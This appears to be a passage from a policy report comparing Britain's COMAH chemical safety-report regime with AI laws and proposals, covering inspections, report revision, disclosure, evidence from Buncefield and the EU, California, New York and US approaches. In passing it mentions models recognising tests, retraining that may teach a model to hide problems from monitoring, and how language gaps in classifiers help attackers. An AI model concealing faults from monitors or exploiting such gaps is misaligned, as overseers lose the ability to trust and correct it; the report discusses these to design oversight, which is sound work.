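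Access to unreleased models would let inspectors confirm that the model that staff are using is the one described in the report, and run tests that the developer has not seen. Interviews could reveal what logs don't record. An inspector could ask the engineers who handle monitoring alerts to go through a recent alert step by step, and ask anyone who argued for a higher risk rating what worried them. Staff should be able to answer without a manager in the room.

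The COMAH Competent Authority's *Major Hazard Leadership Delivery Guide* (2022) covers both routine inspection of a company's leadership and the investigation of leadership failures after a major accident. At an AI developer, an inspector could also ask senior managers who has the authority to delay a release and when that person last used it.

Giving inspectors and evaluators access carries risks. An inspector who took away a copy of a model's weights would give thieves another target, so inspectors should do most of their work on the company's own machines. Evaluators who work with the developer's staff every day may also start to share their assumptions, which is a reason to rotate them.

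For now, inspectors would be much better at catching neglect than determined deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scale of AI audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception. Visits to data centres are feasible now, although they take a lot of labour. Inspections would still be worthwhile, since the known failures at Anthropic look like neglect.

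### When a COMAH operator must revise its report

Regulation 10 requires an operator to review its safety report at least every five years. It must also review the report:

- after a major accident at the site
- when new facts or technical knowledge justify it, including lessons from near misses
- when there are advances in how to assess hazards
- before a modification that could significantly affect major accident hazards
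- after a change in the safety management system that could do the same

If the review shows that the report needs revising, the operator must send the revised parts to the authority without delay, or before making any planned modification. If the operator decides that no revision is necessary, it must tell the authority so in writing.

A better method of assessing risk can change the conclusion about a site even if the site stays the same. Britain had no nationally agreed threshold for an intolerable risk to the environment until 2013. Redcliffe Bay is an aviation fuel depot uphill of the Severn Estuary. In a case about access to information on the depot, the First-tier Tribunal (2017) heard that the operator assessed the risk of a major leak after the threshold was agreed, found it intolerable and told the Environment Agency in November 2014. By February 2015 the operator and the Agency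 had agreed an improvement plan.

In the early years, operators seldom revised their reports between five-year reviews. *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8* (Beals, 2004) says that the authority had received far fewer revisions than it expected. (Regulation 8 of COMAH 1999 was the forerunner of today's regulation 10.) Operators had been busy with their first reports, and many were unsure which changes were significant enough to require a revision. Beals, an HSE inspector, thought they were probably still reassessing their risks but not adding the results to their reports. Many saw the report as a requirement to get through, and few had made it part of how they managed safety.

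Beals wanted the five-year review to be a backstop, mainly for small changes that had added up. He favoured a "living safety report", where the operator asks whether the report needs revising each time it approves a change to the plant. But he warned that constant revision could become bureaucratic without improving safety. At the time, an operator that reviewed its report after a change and decided not to revise it did not have to tell the authority. Operators now have to, so the authority can at least question the decision.

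### Which changes should trigger a revised AI report

AI developers change their systems far more often than chemical operators change their plants, so they would need a clearer rule than "significant". These are some possible examples:

| What changes | Revise the report first | Notify the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Its dangerous capabilities exceed the limit in the report | An update stays within the limit |
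| Tools | The model gets live internet access or control over the training of other models | The model gets a calculator |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens a classifier or reduces monitoring | The developer strengthens a classifier |
| Users | A new group gets access with weaker screening, or the developer publishes the weights | More customers join on the same terms |
| Organisation | The developer relaxes a risk threshold or changes who can stop a release | A qualified successor takes over a safety post |

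Most of these changes do not alter the model itself. A model that was safe in a closed test environment may be dangerous with internet access.

A developer could make the rule easier to apply by listing in the report the assumptions its argument depends on, such as "the model has no live internet access" or "classifiers screen all outside users". The developer would then have to revise the report before making any change that would falsify one of them. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the list with the developer's record of changes. The regulator would have to watch for assumptions too vague to contradict.

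The rule should also measure changes from the version the regulator last examined, not from the previous update. Suppose a revision is due when a capability score rises by 10%, and each update raises it by 5%. No update would trigger a revision on its own, but after 15 updates the score would have more than doubled, since 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08.

Some triggers for reviewing the safety report come from outside the company. Someone may publish a way past the classifiers, or researchers may find that models recognise a test the report relies on. The developer can't revise its report before such events, but it should have to review it as soon as it hears of them. It should also be free to tighten a safeguard at once and send the paperwork afterwards. Retraining the model to fix a problem deserves more caution, because the model may just learn to hide the problem from the monitoring.

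A five-year backstop for reviewing safety reports would be pointless for frontier AI. If METR's trend somehow lasted that long, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 100,000. Six months would be more sensible, and is about the interval between Anthropic's first two full risk reports.

### After a major accident

Regulation 26 requires the operator to inform the authority of a major accident as soon as practicable. The operator must then describe the circumstances, the substances involved and the emergency measures as the information becomes available, and explain how it will prevent a recurrence. The authority must gather enough evidence for a full analysis of the technical, organisational and managerial causes, make sure the operator takes remedial action, and recommend preventive measures. The local authority must inform the people likely to be affected.

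Reporting in stages would suit AI, because a developer may know within hours that its model has broken into another company's system but need weeks to find out why. Investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the tools it could use and the logs, so the developer should have to preserve them immediately.

AI developers may find it harder to notice an accident than to report it. People near a chemical works can see a fire, but Anthropic's classifiers were off for almost a year before anyone realised. A duty to report quickly would not have helped during that time without a separate duty to look for such failures.

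The lessons should also reach other companies. When an investigation reveals a problem that other COMAH sites may share, the authority sends them a safety alert. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator could privately warn all of them about a new way to bypass safeguards, and publish the details once they had fixed the weakness.

### What people near a chemical site can find out

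Regulation 17 requires the authority to publish basic information about every COMAH site, including what the operator does there, the general type of hazard, what to do in an accident and the date of the last routine site visit. For upper tier sites, the authority must also publish a summary of the main accident scenarios and the measures to control them. HSE's *Submitting public information to the Competent Authority* explains that people can search online by operator, site name or postcode, but not by substance.

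Regulation 18 requires upper tier operators to send safety instructions, without being asked, to everyone likely to be in the area that an accident could affect, and to schools and hospitals there. Operators must review the instructions at least every three years and resend them at least every five years.

The safety report itself is much harder to obtain. COMAH 1999 was supposed to put the reports on public registers, but only a few were there when a minister ordered their removal in November 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. He told Parliament this was "a temporary measure", to last while officials took out sensitive details (Hansard, 2001), but the order was still in force more than 12 years later. *Developing options for providing COMAH site information to the public* (Durling, Gaskarth and colleagues) said that the European Commission would not accept a blanket ban after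 June 2015, when the new directive took effect.

Durling and colleagues, who worked for the regulators, drafted public summaries for nine real sites to see what they could safely include. The government wanted them to write "flammable gas" instead of naming hydrogen. Maps could also reveal too much. On a map of an invented site, the curved edge of the danger zone showed that there were two places where a major accident could start. They redrew the boundary to follow local streets, which hid the two places and was more useful to residents.

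Anyone can now ask for a safety report. Under regulation 19, the operator tells the authority which parts it thinks should stay secret and why, and the authority must take this into account when it answers a request. A requester can challenge the answer. The Information Commissioner's Office (2020), which rules on such disputes, decided that HSE could withhold parts of the Redcliffe Bay report for security reasons but had taken too long to respond.

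HSE has become less open in general. Baker reported in *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter of FOI requests* that HSE answered only 24% of freedom of information requests in full in the second quarter of 2025, down from 49% three years earlier. These figures cover all of HSE's work. Requests for environmental information, including many about COMAH sites, come under separate rules.

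### What an AI developer could publish

The 2017 Redcliffe Bay case is the most useful for AI because it concerned the risk figures themselves. A resident wanted to compare the risks before and after the agreed improvements. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that local people had a strong interest in knowing, but refused disclosure. It reasoned that an attacker who knew how much each measure reduced a risk could "reverse engineer" the figures to increase the risk. Facts that seem harmless alone could also help an attacker who pieced them together.

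The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. Suppose a report said that a developer's classifiers stop 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 80% in another language. An attacker would know which language to use, and would need five attempts on average instead of 100 (if each attempt is independent). A developer could divide its information roughly like this:

| Subject | For the public | For the regulator only |
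| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | The kinds of harm the model could contribute to, and how seriously | The test questions and the model's answers |
| Misuse safeguards | Which groups of users they cover, and the overall result of outside tests | Success rates for each method of attack |
| Security | The standard the company meets, and who checked | The network layout, and who can reach the weights |
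| Inspections | The date, the topics and the number of overdue actions | Faults that the company has not yet fixed |
| Incidents | What happened and what the company changed | Details that would let someone repeat it |

Another reason to keep test questions secret is that, if they appear online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass without being any safer. Some information needs to stay secret only for a short time, so a developer could publish much more about an attack once it no longer works. Given the experience of 2001, the law should set a date by which the public version has to appear.

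Regulation 18 has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a model has no surrounding area whose residents could be warned. The closest equivalent would be to warn organisations that a particular danger could affect, such as hospitals that depend on the model or the maintainers of widely used software.

The tribunal accepted secrecy partly because the Environment Agency had seen the full figures. When the resident compared himself to someone checking a company's accounts, the tribunal replied that the public were not the auditors. But residents had some reason to want a second opinion. Nobody in the case disputed that the risk of a major leak had been unacceptable for the previous ten years, although the agency denied allowing the depot to run at an intolerable risk.

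Keeping AI safety reports secret is justified only to the extent that the regulator can criticise what it reads, and a new regulator would have no record of doing so. It should therefore let a few independent experts with security clearance read the full report. They would have to keep the details secret, but they should be free to publish their overall judgement without the consent of the developer or the regulator.

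## What studies and accidents show about the regime's results

Accident figures do not show that COMAH has made major accidents rarer. In 2013 the competent authority told Focus on Enforcement that COMAH sites typically had five accidents a year serious enough to report to the EU, and that the number had been fairly constant for some time. The regime may still have prevented some accidents, because some companies had cut staff and investment in those years, which might otherwise have made accidents more common.

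### Why accident counts settle little

According to the OECD, the benefits of chemical safety rules are hard to measure because nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without the rules, there is little standardised data on accidents and their costs, and serious accidents are too rare for reliable statistics.

HSE met the last problem when it set out to evaluate the safety report in the early 2000s. COMAH 1999 had brought about 120 sites into the upper tier for the first time, and HSE wanted to know whether this made them safer. Suppose that all of Britain's 950 or so COMAH sites had an equal share of the five accidents a year. Over five years, the 120 sites would then expect

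5 × (120 ÷ 950) × 5 ≈ 3.2 accidents

or 1.6 if writing safety reports had halved the risk. By the standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution), the chance of seeing no more than one accident is about 53% if the risk has halved and 18% if it has not changed at all. Even a result as good as one accident in five years could easily be luck.

Counting lesser incidents gives larger numbers, but many of those incidents have little to do with major hazards. For example, general accident statistics also include a worker slipping on a wet floor at a chemical plant.

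### A survey of sites new to the upper tier

HSE therefore decided to combine data on incidents and enforcement with surveys of the people involved. Thomas (2003), in *COMAH Safety Report Regime*, explains the design. The 120 new upper tier sites were the main group, and HSE chose two others for comparison:

| Group | Before COMAH 1999 | Under COMAH 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New upper tier sites | No safety report | A safety report that demonstrates the measures are sufficient |
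| Existing upper tier sites | A safety report under CIMAH, mainly descriptive | A safety report that demonstrates the measures are sufficient |
| Lower tier sites | No safety report | An accident prevention policy, but no safety report |

The comparison groups were meant to indicate how the new sites would have performed if they had stayed out of the upper tier. HSE concentrated on comparison sites just above or just below the threshold, since these would resemble the new sites most closely. It hired the consultancy Entec to survey operators anonymously so they could criticise the regime freely. HSE's own audit team questioned about 45 inspectors by email, partly to check what the operators said.

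Entec sent questionnaires to 303 sites and carried out 43 interviews. According to HSE's *Safety report regime*, half of the sites replied, and 90% had made some change to their arrangements for major hazards because of COMAH. When asked what would have happened without COMAH, 55% said the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer.

These results are encouraging, particularly the 55%, because they suggest the regime did more than make companies write down what they were already doing. But the sites that replied may have been the more conscientious ones. If none of the others had changed anything, the 90% would fall to 45% of the sites Entec approached. The new upper tier sites also had a higher response rate, 66%, which implies a rate of only about 40% in the comparison groups. Thomas had expected this imbalance, because HSE planned to press the new sites harder for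 replies.

Another weakness of the comparison is that lower tier sites were also under COMAH, so a change made "because of COMAH" might have come from the prevention policy or an inspection rather than the safety report. The 90% figure therefore does not isolate the effect of writing a report, and HSE's summary does not break it down by group. The figure also covers everything from a new shut-off valve to a reworded procedure.

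The study also found that writing a report helped companies to identify where changes were needed but could delay those changes, presumably because the same few specialists had to do both jobs. It concluded that the cost to industry had been significant and that value for money was "finely balanced".

### How two chemical sites experienced it

*Evaluating the Impact of the COMAH Regime on Chemical Manufacturing Sites* (Beale, 2004) describes in more detail what such changes involved. Beale worked for Ciba, a chemical company with two upper tier sites, at Bradford and Grimsby. The paper covers six years of working under COMAH, which Beale describes with both pride and exasperation.

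Ciba's safety reports were too large to hand out on paper, so the company put them on its internal network, where very few staff opened them. A handful of specialists came to understand the hazards very well, but the plant operators learned little. Ciba responded with training courses for 1,200 staff, including 31 on particular plants. Training was only one of the costs of compliance, and it came to about £320,000, or about £270 per person. Preparing the courses cost about £20,000, the tutors £120,000 and the overtime £180,000.

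The reports did lead to better management. Before COMAH, neither site had a systematic way of deciding where to spend money on reducing major risks. Ciba collected the weaknesses it found while writing the reports into one improvement plan. Under that plan, it removed some dangerous substances from a site. It later made the approach a company-wide standard so that managers could compare safety projects in different countries.

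Some improvements proved impossible. Engineers could not always fit automatic cut-offs because the vessels had too few connections, and chemicals from elsewhere on the site contaminated some gas detectors, causing false readings. The UK managers also had to ask for money from a head office in a country whose law did not recognise ALARP.

Ciba's sharpest disagreement with the competent authority was over whether to keep a written record of the safer alternatives it rejected. Its engineers constantly considered such alternatives when they analysed a new project, but usually didn't write the discussion down. The authority wanted them to. Ciba's most experienced analysts feared that recording every rejected option would slow the meetings, bore the participants and make the analysis worse. They may have been right about the meetings, but without a record, an inspector who was not in the room cannot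 tell a careful rejection from an option that nobody considered. Ciba proposed a short summary of the options at the end of each analysis, which sounds sensible, though the authority was not fully satisfied with it.

Beale was describing his own employer's sites, and a company that presents a conference paper on its safety management is unlikely to be typical. Still, the removal of dangerous substances is hard to dismiss as mere paperwork.

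### What operators pay, and what they think of it

HSE also published *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999*. The competent authority commissioned the study to estimate the costs and benefits of the regulations as far as possible and compare them with the government's forecast. The study was not meant to explain why some sites performed better than others.

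According to the 2013 review by Focus on Enforcement, the authority recovered about £3.5m in charges from chemical manufacturers and warehouses in 2011/12, an average of £17,500 for each of 200 companies. Refineries and other complex sites paid the most, while half of the remaining COMAH sites received bills under £5,000. One company said its annual charge had risen from £20,000 to £120,000. These sums do not include companies' staff time or consultants' fees, which one respondent called a hidden cost.

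Companies told the review that they accepted the need for COMAH, but many doubted the value of the safety report. Some thought a shorter document could achieve the same, and one said the report took a lot of effort without improving the company's existing systems. Another feared the report was becoming an end in itself. But a company with a good inspector thought the regime was essential to the industry and that the inspector added value to its management.

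Charging by the hour had side effects. Some operators said it was starting to discourage them from asking inspectors for advice, since they might be billed for the request and then billed more for an inspection to check the outcome. Some had postponed investments. Others deliberately kept their stocks below the thresholds, and a few small trade bodies advised members not to grow to the point where the regime would apply to them. Some of this avoidance makes sites safer, but a company may also turn away business it could have handled safely.

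The review team spent only six to eight weeks on fieldwork and relied on companies and trade bodies that chose to take part. Its findings are good evidence of what annoyed operators, but much weaker evidence of how many operators felt that way, and they provide almost no evidence about safety.

### Performance reports and statutory reviews

The COMAH Strategic Forum's 2016/17 performance report records 48 "dangerous occurrences" at COMAH sites that year, about one for every 18 of the 884 sites. These are incidents with a high potential to kill or seriously injure someone. Of the 48, 26 were escapes of flammable substances and four were explosions or fires.

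The 48 and the 100 or so serious incidents a year that the authority had reported in 2013 are based on different definitions, so they do not show that the number halved. The forum also warns readers not to draw trends from the inspection ratings in its report. Inspectors rate only the sites they visit, and they return more often to sites that perform badly, so the ratings would look poor even if most of the industry was doing well. A series of annual reports might have solved part of this problem, but HSE's *Notification forms and free leaflets* page lists only the one for 2016/17.

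The 2015 regulations require HSE to review after five years whether they have met their objectives. For its *COMAH 2015 post-implementation review (PIR)*, HSE invited site operators, emergency planners and emergency responders to complete a 10 to 15 minute survey. Such a survey can show which duties people consider useful or burdensome, but not how many accidents the regulations prevented.

The equivalent offshore review had similar limits, although it added workshops and interviews. HSE reported that most of the duty-holders, safety representatives and regulators who responded thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards on an offshore installation. The agreement of workers' representatives is some evidence for this view, since they have less reason than managers to defend a document that managers wrote. But everyone HSE asked worked within the regime and had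 little experience of an alternative.

### Buncefield: how a tank overflowed

The most thorough evidence about COMAH comes from an accident at Buncefield, the UK's fifth largest fuel distribution depot, near Hemel Hempstead. Three companies had sites there, all of them upper tier. The largest explosion began at Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron. After the criminal trials ended in 2010, the COMAH Competent Authority published its account of the causes, *Buncefield*.

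On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into HOSL's Tank 912. A gauge showed staff the fuel level and set off alarms as the level rose, and a separate switch near the top of the tank was meant to stop the flow automatically. At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The control room screen showed a steady level while the tank went on filling, so no alarms sounded. The switch did not work either. By 5.37 petrol was pouring out of the vents in the roof.

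A cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and warned the staff, and at 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people and set fire to over 20 tanks, which burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was almost empty.

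The switch had failed because its padlock was missing. The padlock held the switch's test lever horizontal, and without it the lever could drop into a position that disabled the switch. The manufacturer had not explained this clearly, and the contractor that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody found the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

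Suppose an analyst had assumed that the gauge and the switch would each fail one time in 100 (an invented figure). If the failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 10,000. But the switch was disabled, so the tank depended on the gauge alone. The same contractor looked after both devices, and the same managers failed to supervise that contractor, so the two protections shared a weakness that would not appear on a diagram of the equipment.

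The walls around the tanks, which should have held any spilled fuel, also leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through them. Fuel and firefighting foam flowed off the site and polluted the groundwater beneath it.

### The safety report at Buncefield

HOSL had the safety report the law required, but a contractor wrote it and HOSL's board never scrutinised it. The board met only twice a year, and the company had no employees because Total's staff ran the site.

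The COMAH Competent Authority found that the report described a better-run depot than the one that existed:

| What HOSL wrote in its safety report | What investigators found |
| --- | --- |
| The walls around the tanks complied with industry codes | Many joints were neither leakproof nor fire-resistant, as the codes required |
| It had critically reviewed its list of safety-critical parts after assessing the risks | The list had no real rationale and was inaccurate |
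| It would formally assess any replacement of critical equipment | It did not do so when it replaced the switch on Tank 912 in 2004 |

The authority called parts of the report "aspirational". It believed that HOSL would have found the walls inadequate if it had checked their detailed design while preparing the report. On this view, the duty to write a report was sound, but HOSL carried it out poorly. The court convicted HOSL of failing to take all measures necessary and fined it £1m for that offence. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies had to pay almost £10m in total in fines and costs.

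Outside auditors had also checked whether HOSL had safety systems, but not whether those systems were any good or whether staff followed them. In 2004 the auditors recommended that HOSL make sure the people managing its contractors were competent, but HOSL apparently did little about it.

Even an honest and careful report would probably have missed the size of the explosion. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the emergency preparedness for, response to and recovery from incidents* (2007) explains that before the accident nobody considered a massive vapour cloud explosion at a fuel depot a credible risk. The site had planned for nothing worse than a fire in a single tank. Such a report could still have prevented the explosion, because the cloud would not have formed if HOSL had controlled the filling of its tanks as carefully as the risk of even a single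 fire justified.

### What the investigation said about the regulator

An operator whose safety report did not match its site should eventually have come into conflict with the competent authority, but it is surprisingly hard to establish whether it did. Under terms of reference published by the UK Government, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board had to examine how HSE and the Environment Agency had regulated Buncefield under COMAH. In its 2007 recommendations, the Board criticised one aspect of the regulators' work, the mismatch between the guidance for operators on writing emergency plans and the guidance inspectors used to judge those plans. It asked the authority to revise the guidance and to make sure that fuel depots planned for explosions and for fires in several tanks.

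In its account of the causes, the authority is candid about HOSL, Total and the contractors, but it does not discuss how its assessors had examined HOSL's safety report. Notes from a 2018 workshop, on the website of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest that HSE had not finished assessing the report more than two years after receiving it. The notes put a question mark after this, so it is a lead to follow up, not an established fact. If it is true, HOSL had operated all that time without the regulator's conclusions, which the law allows existing sites to do.

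The arrangements for the investigation made such questions awkward. The Board had an independent chairman, Lord Newton, but HSE and the Environment Agency investigated the causes, and he delivered his final report to their boards. Roy Tozer, a lawyer who had represented Total, later told SHP, a health and safety magazine, that responsibilities needed to be assessed openly. Total had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, though Tozer stressed that he was not speaking on its behalf. His point was still fair, because a regulator is poorly placed to investigate its own mistakes.

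The changes the authority made afterwards suggest what it thought had been wrong. Focus on Enforcement recorded that the authority moved effort from reading safety reports in the office to inspecting sites, and recruited specialists such as mechanical engineers to fill long-vacant posts. The Environment Agency gave its COMAH work to fewer inspectors so that each would gain more experience. The authority also agreed higher standards with industry and unions for every site that stores large quantities of petrol, and monitored the upgrades.

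### Twenty years without another Buncefield

The British Safety Council's *Buncefield explosion 20 years on* quotes Ken Rivers, an HSE board member and former chair of the COMAH Strategic Forum, as saying in 2025 that the Buncefield accident had led to "profound changes" in leadership and in how industry and the regulator work together. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) estimates that the accident cost more than £1 billion. Britain has not had as costly an industrial accident since.

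This quiet period is welcome but proves little. IChemE's *Progress on process safety since Buncefield* (2015) describes the explosion as Britain's biggest since 1974, the year of Flixborough. If explosions on this scale happen on average once every 31 years, the chance of going 20 years without one is

e^(−20 ÷ 31) ≈ 52%

So two quiet decades were slightly more likely than not even if nothing had improved.

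The cost of Buncefield helps explain why the survey of new upper tier sites found value for money so finely balanced. Roche and Munday, in *Modelling the human and economic costs of major industrial accidents*, use a figure of about £900m at 2008 prices. If COMAH prevents one extra accident of that size every 31 years, it saves about £29m a year, or roughly £31,000 for each of 950 sites. A company that pays the regulator £17,500 a year and spends as much again on its own staff and consultants would then be paying slightly more than its share of the benefit. The regime is clearly worth the money if it also prevents smaller accidents, or one that kills people, but it may not be if it prevents a Buncefield only once a century, and nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth.

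### Do safety cases become paperwork?

Like the Buncefield accident, the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006 followed a safety document that nobody had taken seriously. The Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan that September, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared most of the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards on its list open.

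Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that there is a more basic problem than careless drafting. People who have to show that a system is safe, she says, will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would ask engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does. She also pointed out that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and the studies of COMAH do not add much.

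Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, reached a more favourable view after investigating two disasters. His inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, which killed 167 people, led to the offshore safety case regime. He then led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, which killed 31 people, and supported keeping safety cases for the railways. In his view, a company's managers could use them to keep their safety arrangements consistent and up to date, and an outside body could use them as a reference point when checking those arrangements. He thought the public would not have confidence in the railways without outside checks.

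Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. He suggested calling them "risk cases", to remind writers to look for danger, and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. These changes would address much of the complaint about paperwork. They would also have helped at Ciba, where few staff opened the report, and at HOSL, where a contractor wrote it.

Defenders can also cite HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, which found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk in the North Sea, at a cost to industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. However, HSE was assessing its own regime. The result also may not apply to COMAH, because offshore operators, unlike those under COMAH, need the regulator to accept their safety cases.

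Leveson's objection is harder to answer, because a short, well-written argument can be just as one-sided as a long one. COMAH tries to address it by requiring the operator to ask what more it could do, which at least directs attention to what is missing, and by having an assessor with no stake in the site read the answer. Neither measure was enough at Buncefield. The operator asserted that it complied with the codes, and checking that would have required someone to look at the joints in the walls. The confirmation bias Leveson describes does the most damage when no one who reads the report visits the site.

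### What an AI regulator should measure

A regulator of AI developers would be even less able to prove its worth by counting disasters, because about ten companies are too few to form comparison groups like HSE's and most of the accidents it exists to prevent have never happened. It could still copy the best question in HSE's survey by asking each developer, soon after its first report, what it had changed and whether it would have made the change anyway. Inspectors should then check the answers against the company's records, since a developer, like HOSL with its walls, may describe a safeguard that it only hopes to have. Before the law takes effect, they should also record how well the main safeguards work, so that there is a baseline for later results. After a serious accident, someone independent of the regulator should investigate it and publish what the regulator had known about the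 company, including how much of the safety report it had read.

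## How close AI laws and proposals come to the safety report model

No law for frontier AI developers has all the parts of COMAH. The European Union comes closest, because developers that follow its code of practice send the regulator a report in which they argue that a model's risks are acceptable. California and New York rely mostly on publication. The United Kingdom has no law of this kind for AI, although it has required safety reports from chemical sites for 40 years. The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

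| | Does the developer owe the regulator a report? | Must the regulator reply? | Must the developer wait? | Can the regulator stop the activity? | Who must prove what? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMAH, upper tier | Yes, a safety report | Yes | Yes, for a new site | Yes, and sometimes it must | The operator must demonstrate that it has taken all measures necessary |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, a model report | No | No | Yes | The developer must show that it complies, and the regulator must justify intervening |
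| California, SB 53 | Only summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | No special power | The state must prove a breach |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly incident reports | No | No | No special power | The state must prove a breach |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | No special power | The prosecution must bring a case under general law |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, for the largest developers | No, but a private verifier must | No | Yes, for limited periods | The government must support its order with adequate evidence |

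### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act gave the Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to enforce them from August 2026.

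The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. This is similar to regulation 5 of COMAH, since the developer has to demonstrate compliance whether or not it signs.

Most of the code's reporting requirements resemble COMAH's. A developer gives the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. In the report, the developer explains how it identified and reduced the systemic risks, why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, and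 sooner if something seriously undermines the justification.

But the AI Office does not have to reply, and the developer may release the model on the day it sends the report. In some cases the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. So if the AI Office finds a serious gap, customers will usually already be using the model. The duty to write a model report also depends on release in the EU, so a developer may never have to write one for a model that only its own staff use.

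The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. But the Commission never has a duty to stop a model, however bad the safeguards are.

### California and New York

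California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500m. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

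Under SB 53, the developer's summary is the only regular document that resembles a report to a regulator. The office that receives it mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and other disasters, and the law does not require the office to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for each violation.

SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, but the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. A company could relax a threshold shortly before one of its models crossed it and stay within the law. Under COMAH, an operator that follows its own inadequate procedures still breaches its duty to take all measures necessary.

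New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The bill legislators first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless there is an imminent danger to life.

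New York has also given the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. This could be a better starting point for a regulator than California's choice, because the department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to reading confidential documents from reluctant companies.

### The United Kingdom

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. Developers in Britain are subject to the general duties of the 1974 Act and to ordinary law on matters such as data protection and product safety, but no regulator is entitled to a document explaining why a frontier model is safe.

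The AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only with the developer's agreement. Britain therefore has some of the expertise that a COMAH-style examination would need, but does not require developers to submit anything for it.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), takes a similar voluntary approach. Under the order, developers can give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as more voluntary oversight for national security, short of formal licensing.

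It is hard to tell how voluntary this is in practice. The administration finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. CIO Dive points out that the order gives the government no veto over releases but does not prevent it from using other mechanisms. A company that wants federal contracts, or fears federal retaliation, may feel unable to refuse a request.

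If the government is in effect licensing models, it would be better to do so openly. A developer cannot appeal against an informal refusal, and the public cannot find out which models the government examined or what standard it used. A prohibition under COMAH comes with written reasons and a right of appeal.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create three tiers of duties:

| Developer | Main duties |
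| --- | --- |
| Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Has also spent at least $1bn on AI development and earned more than $50m in the past three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it, with an independent audit each year |
| Has spent at least $10bn and earned more than $5bn in the same period | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

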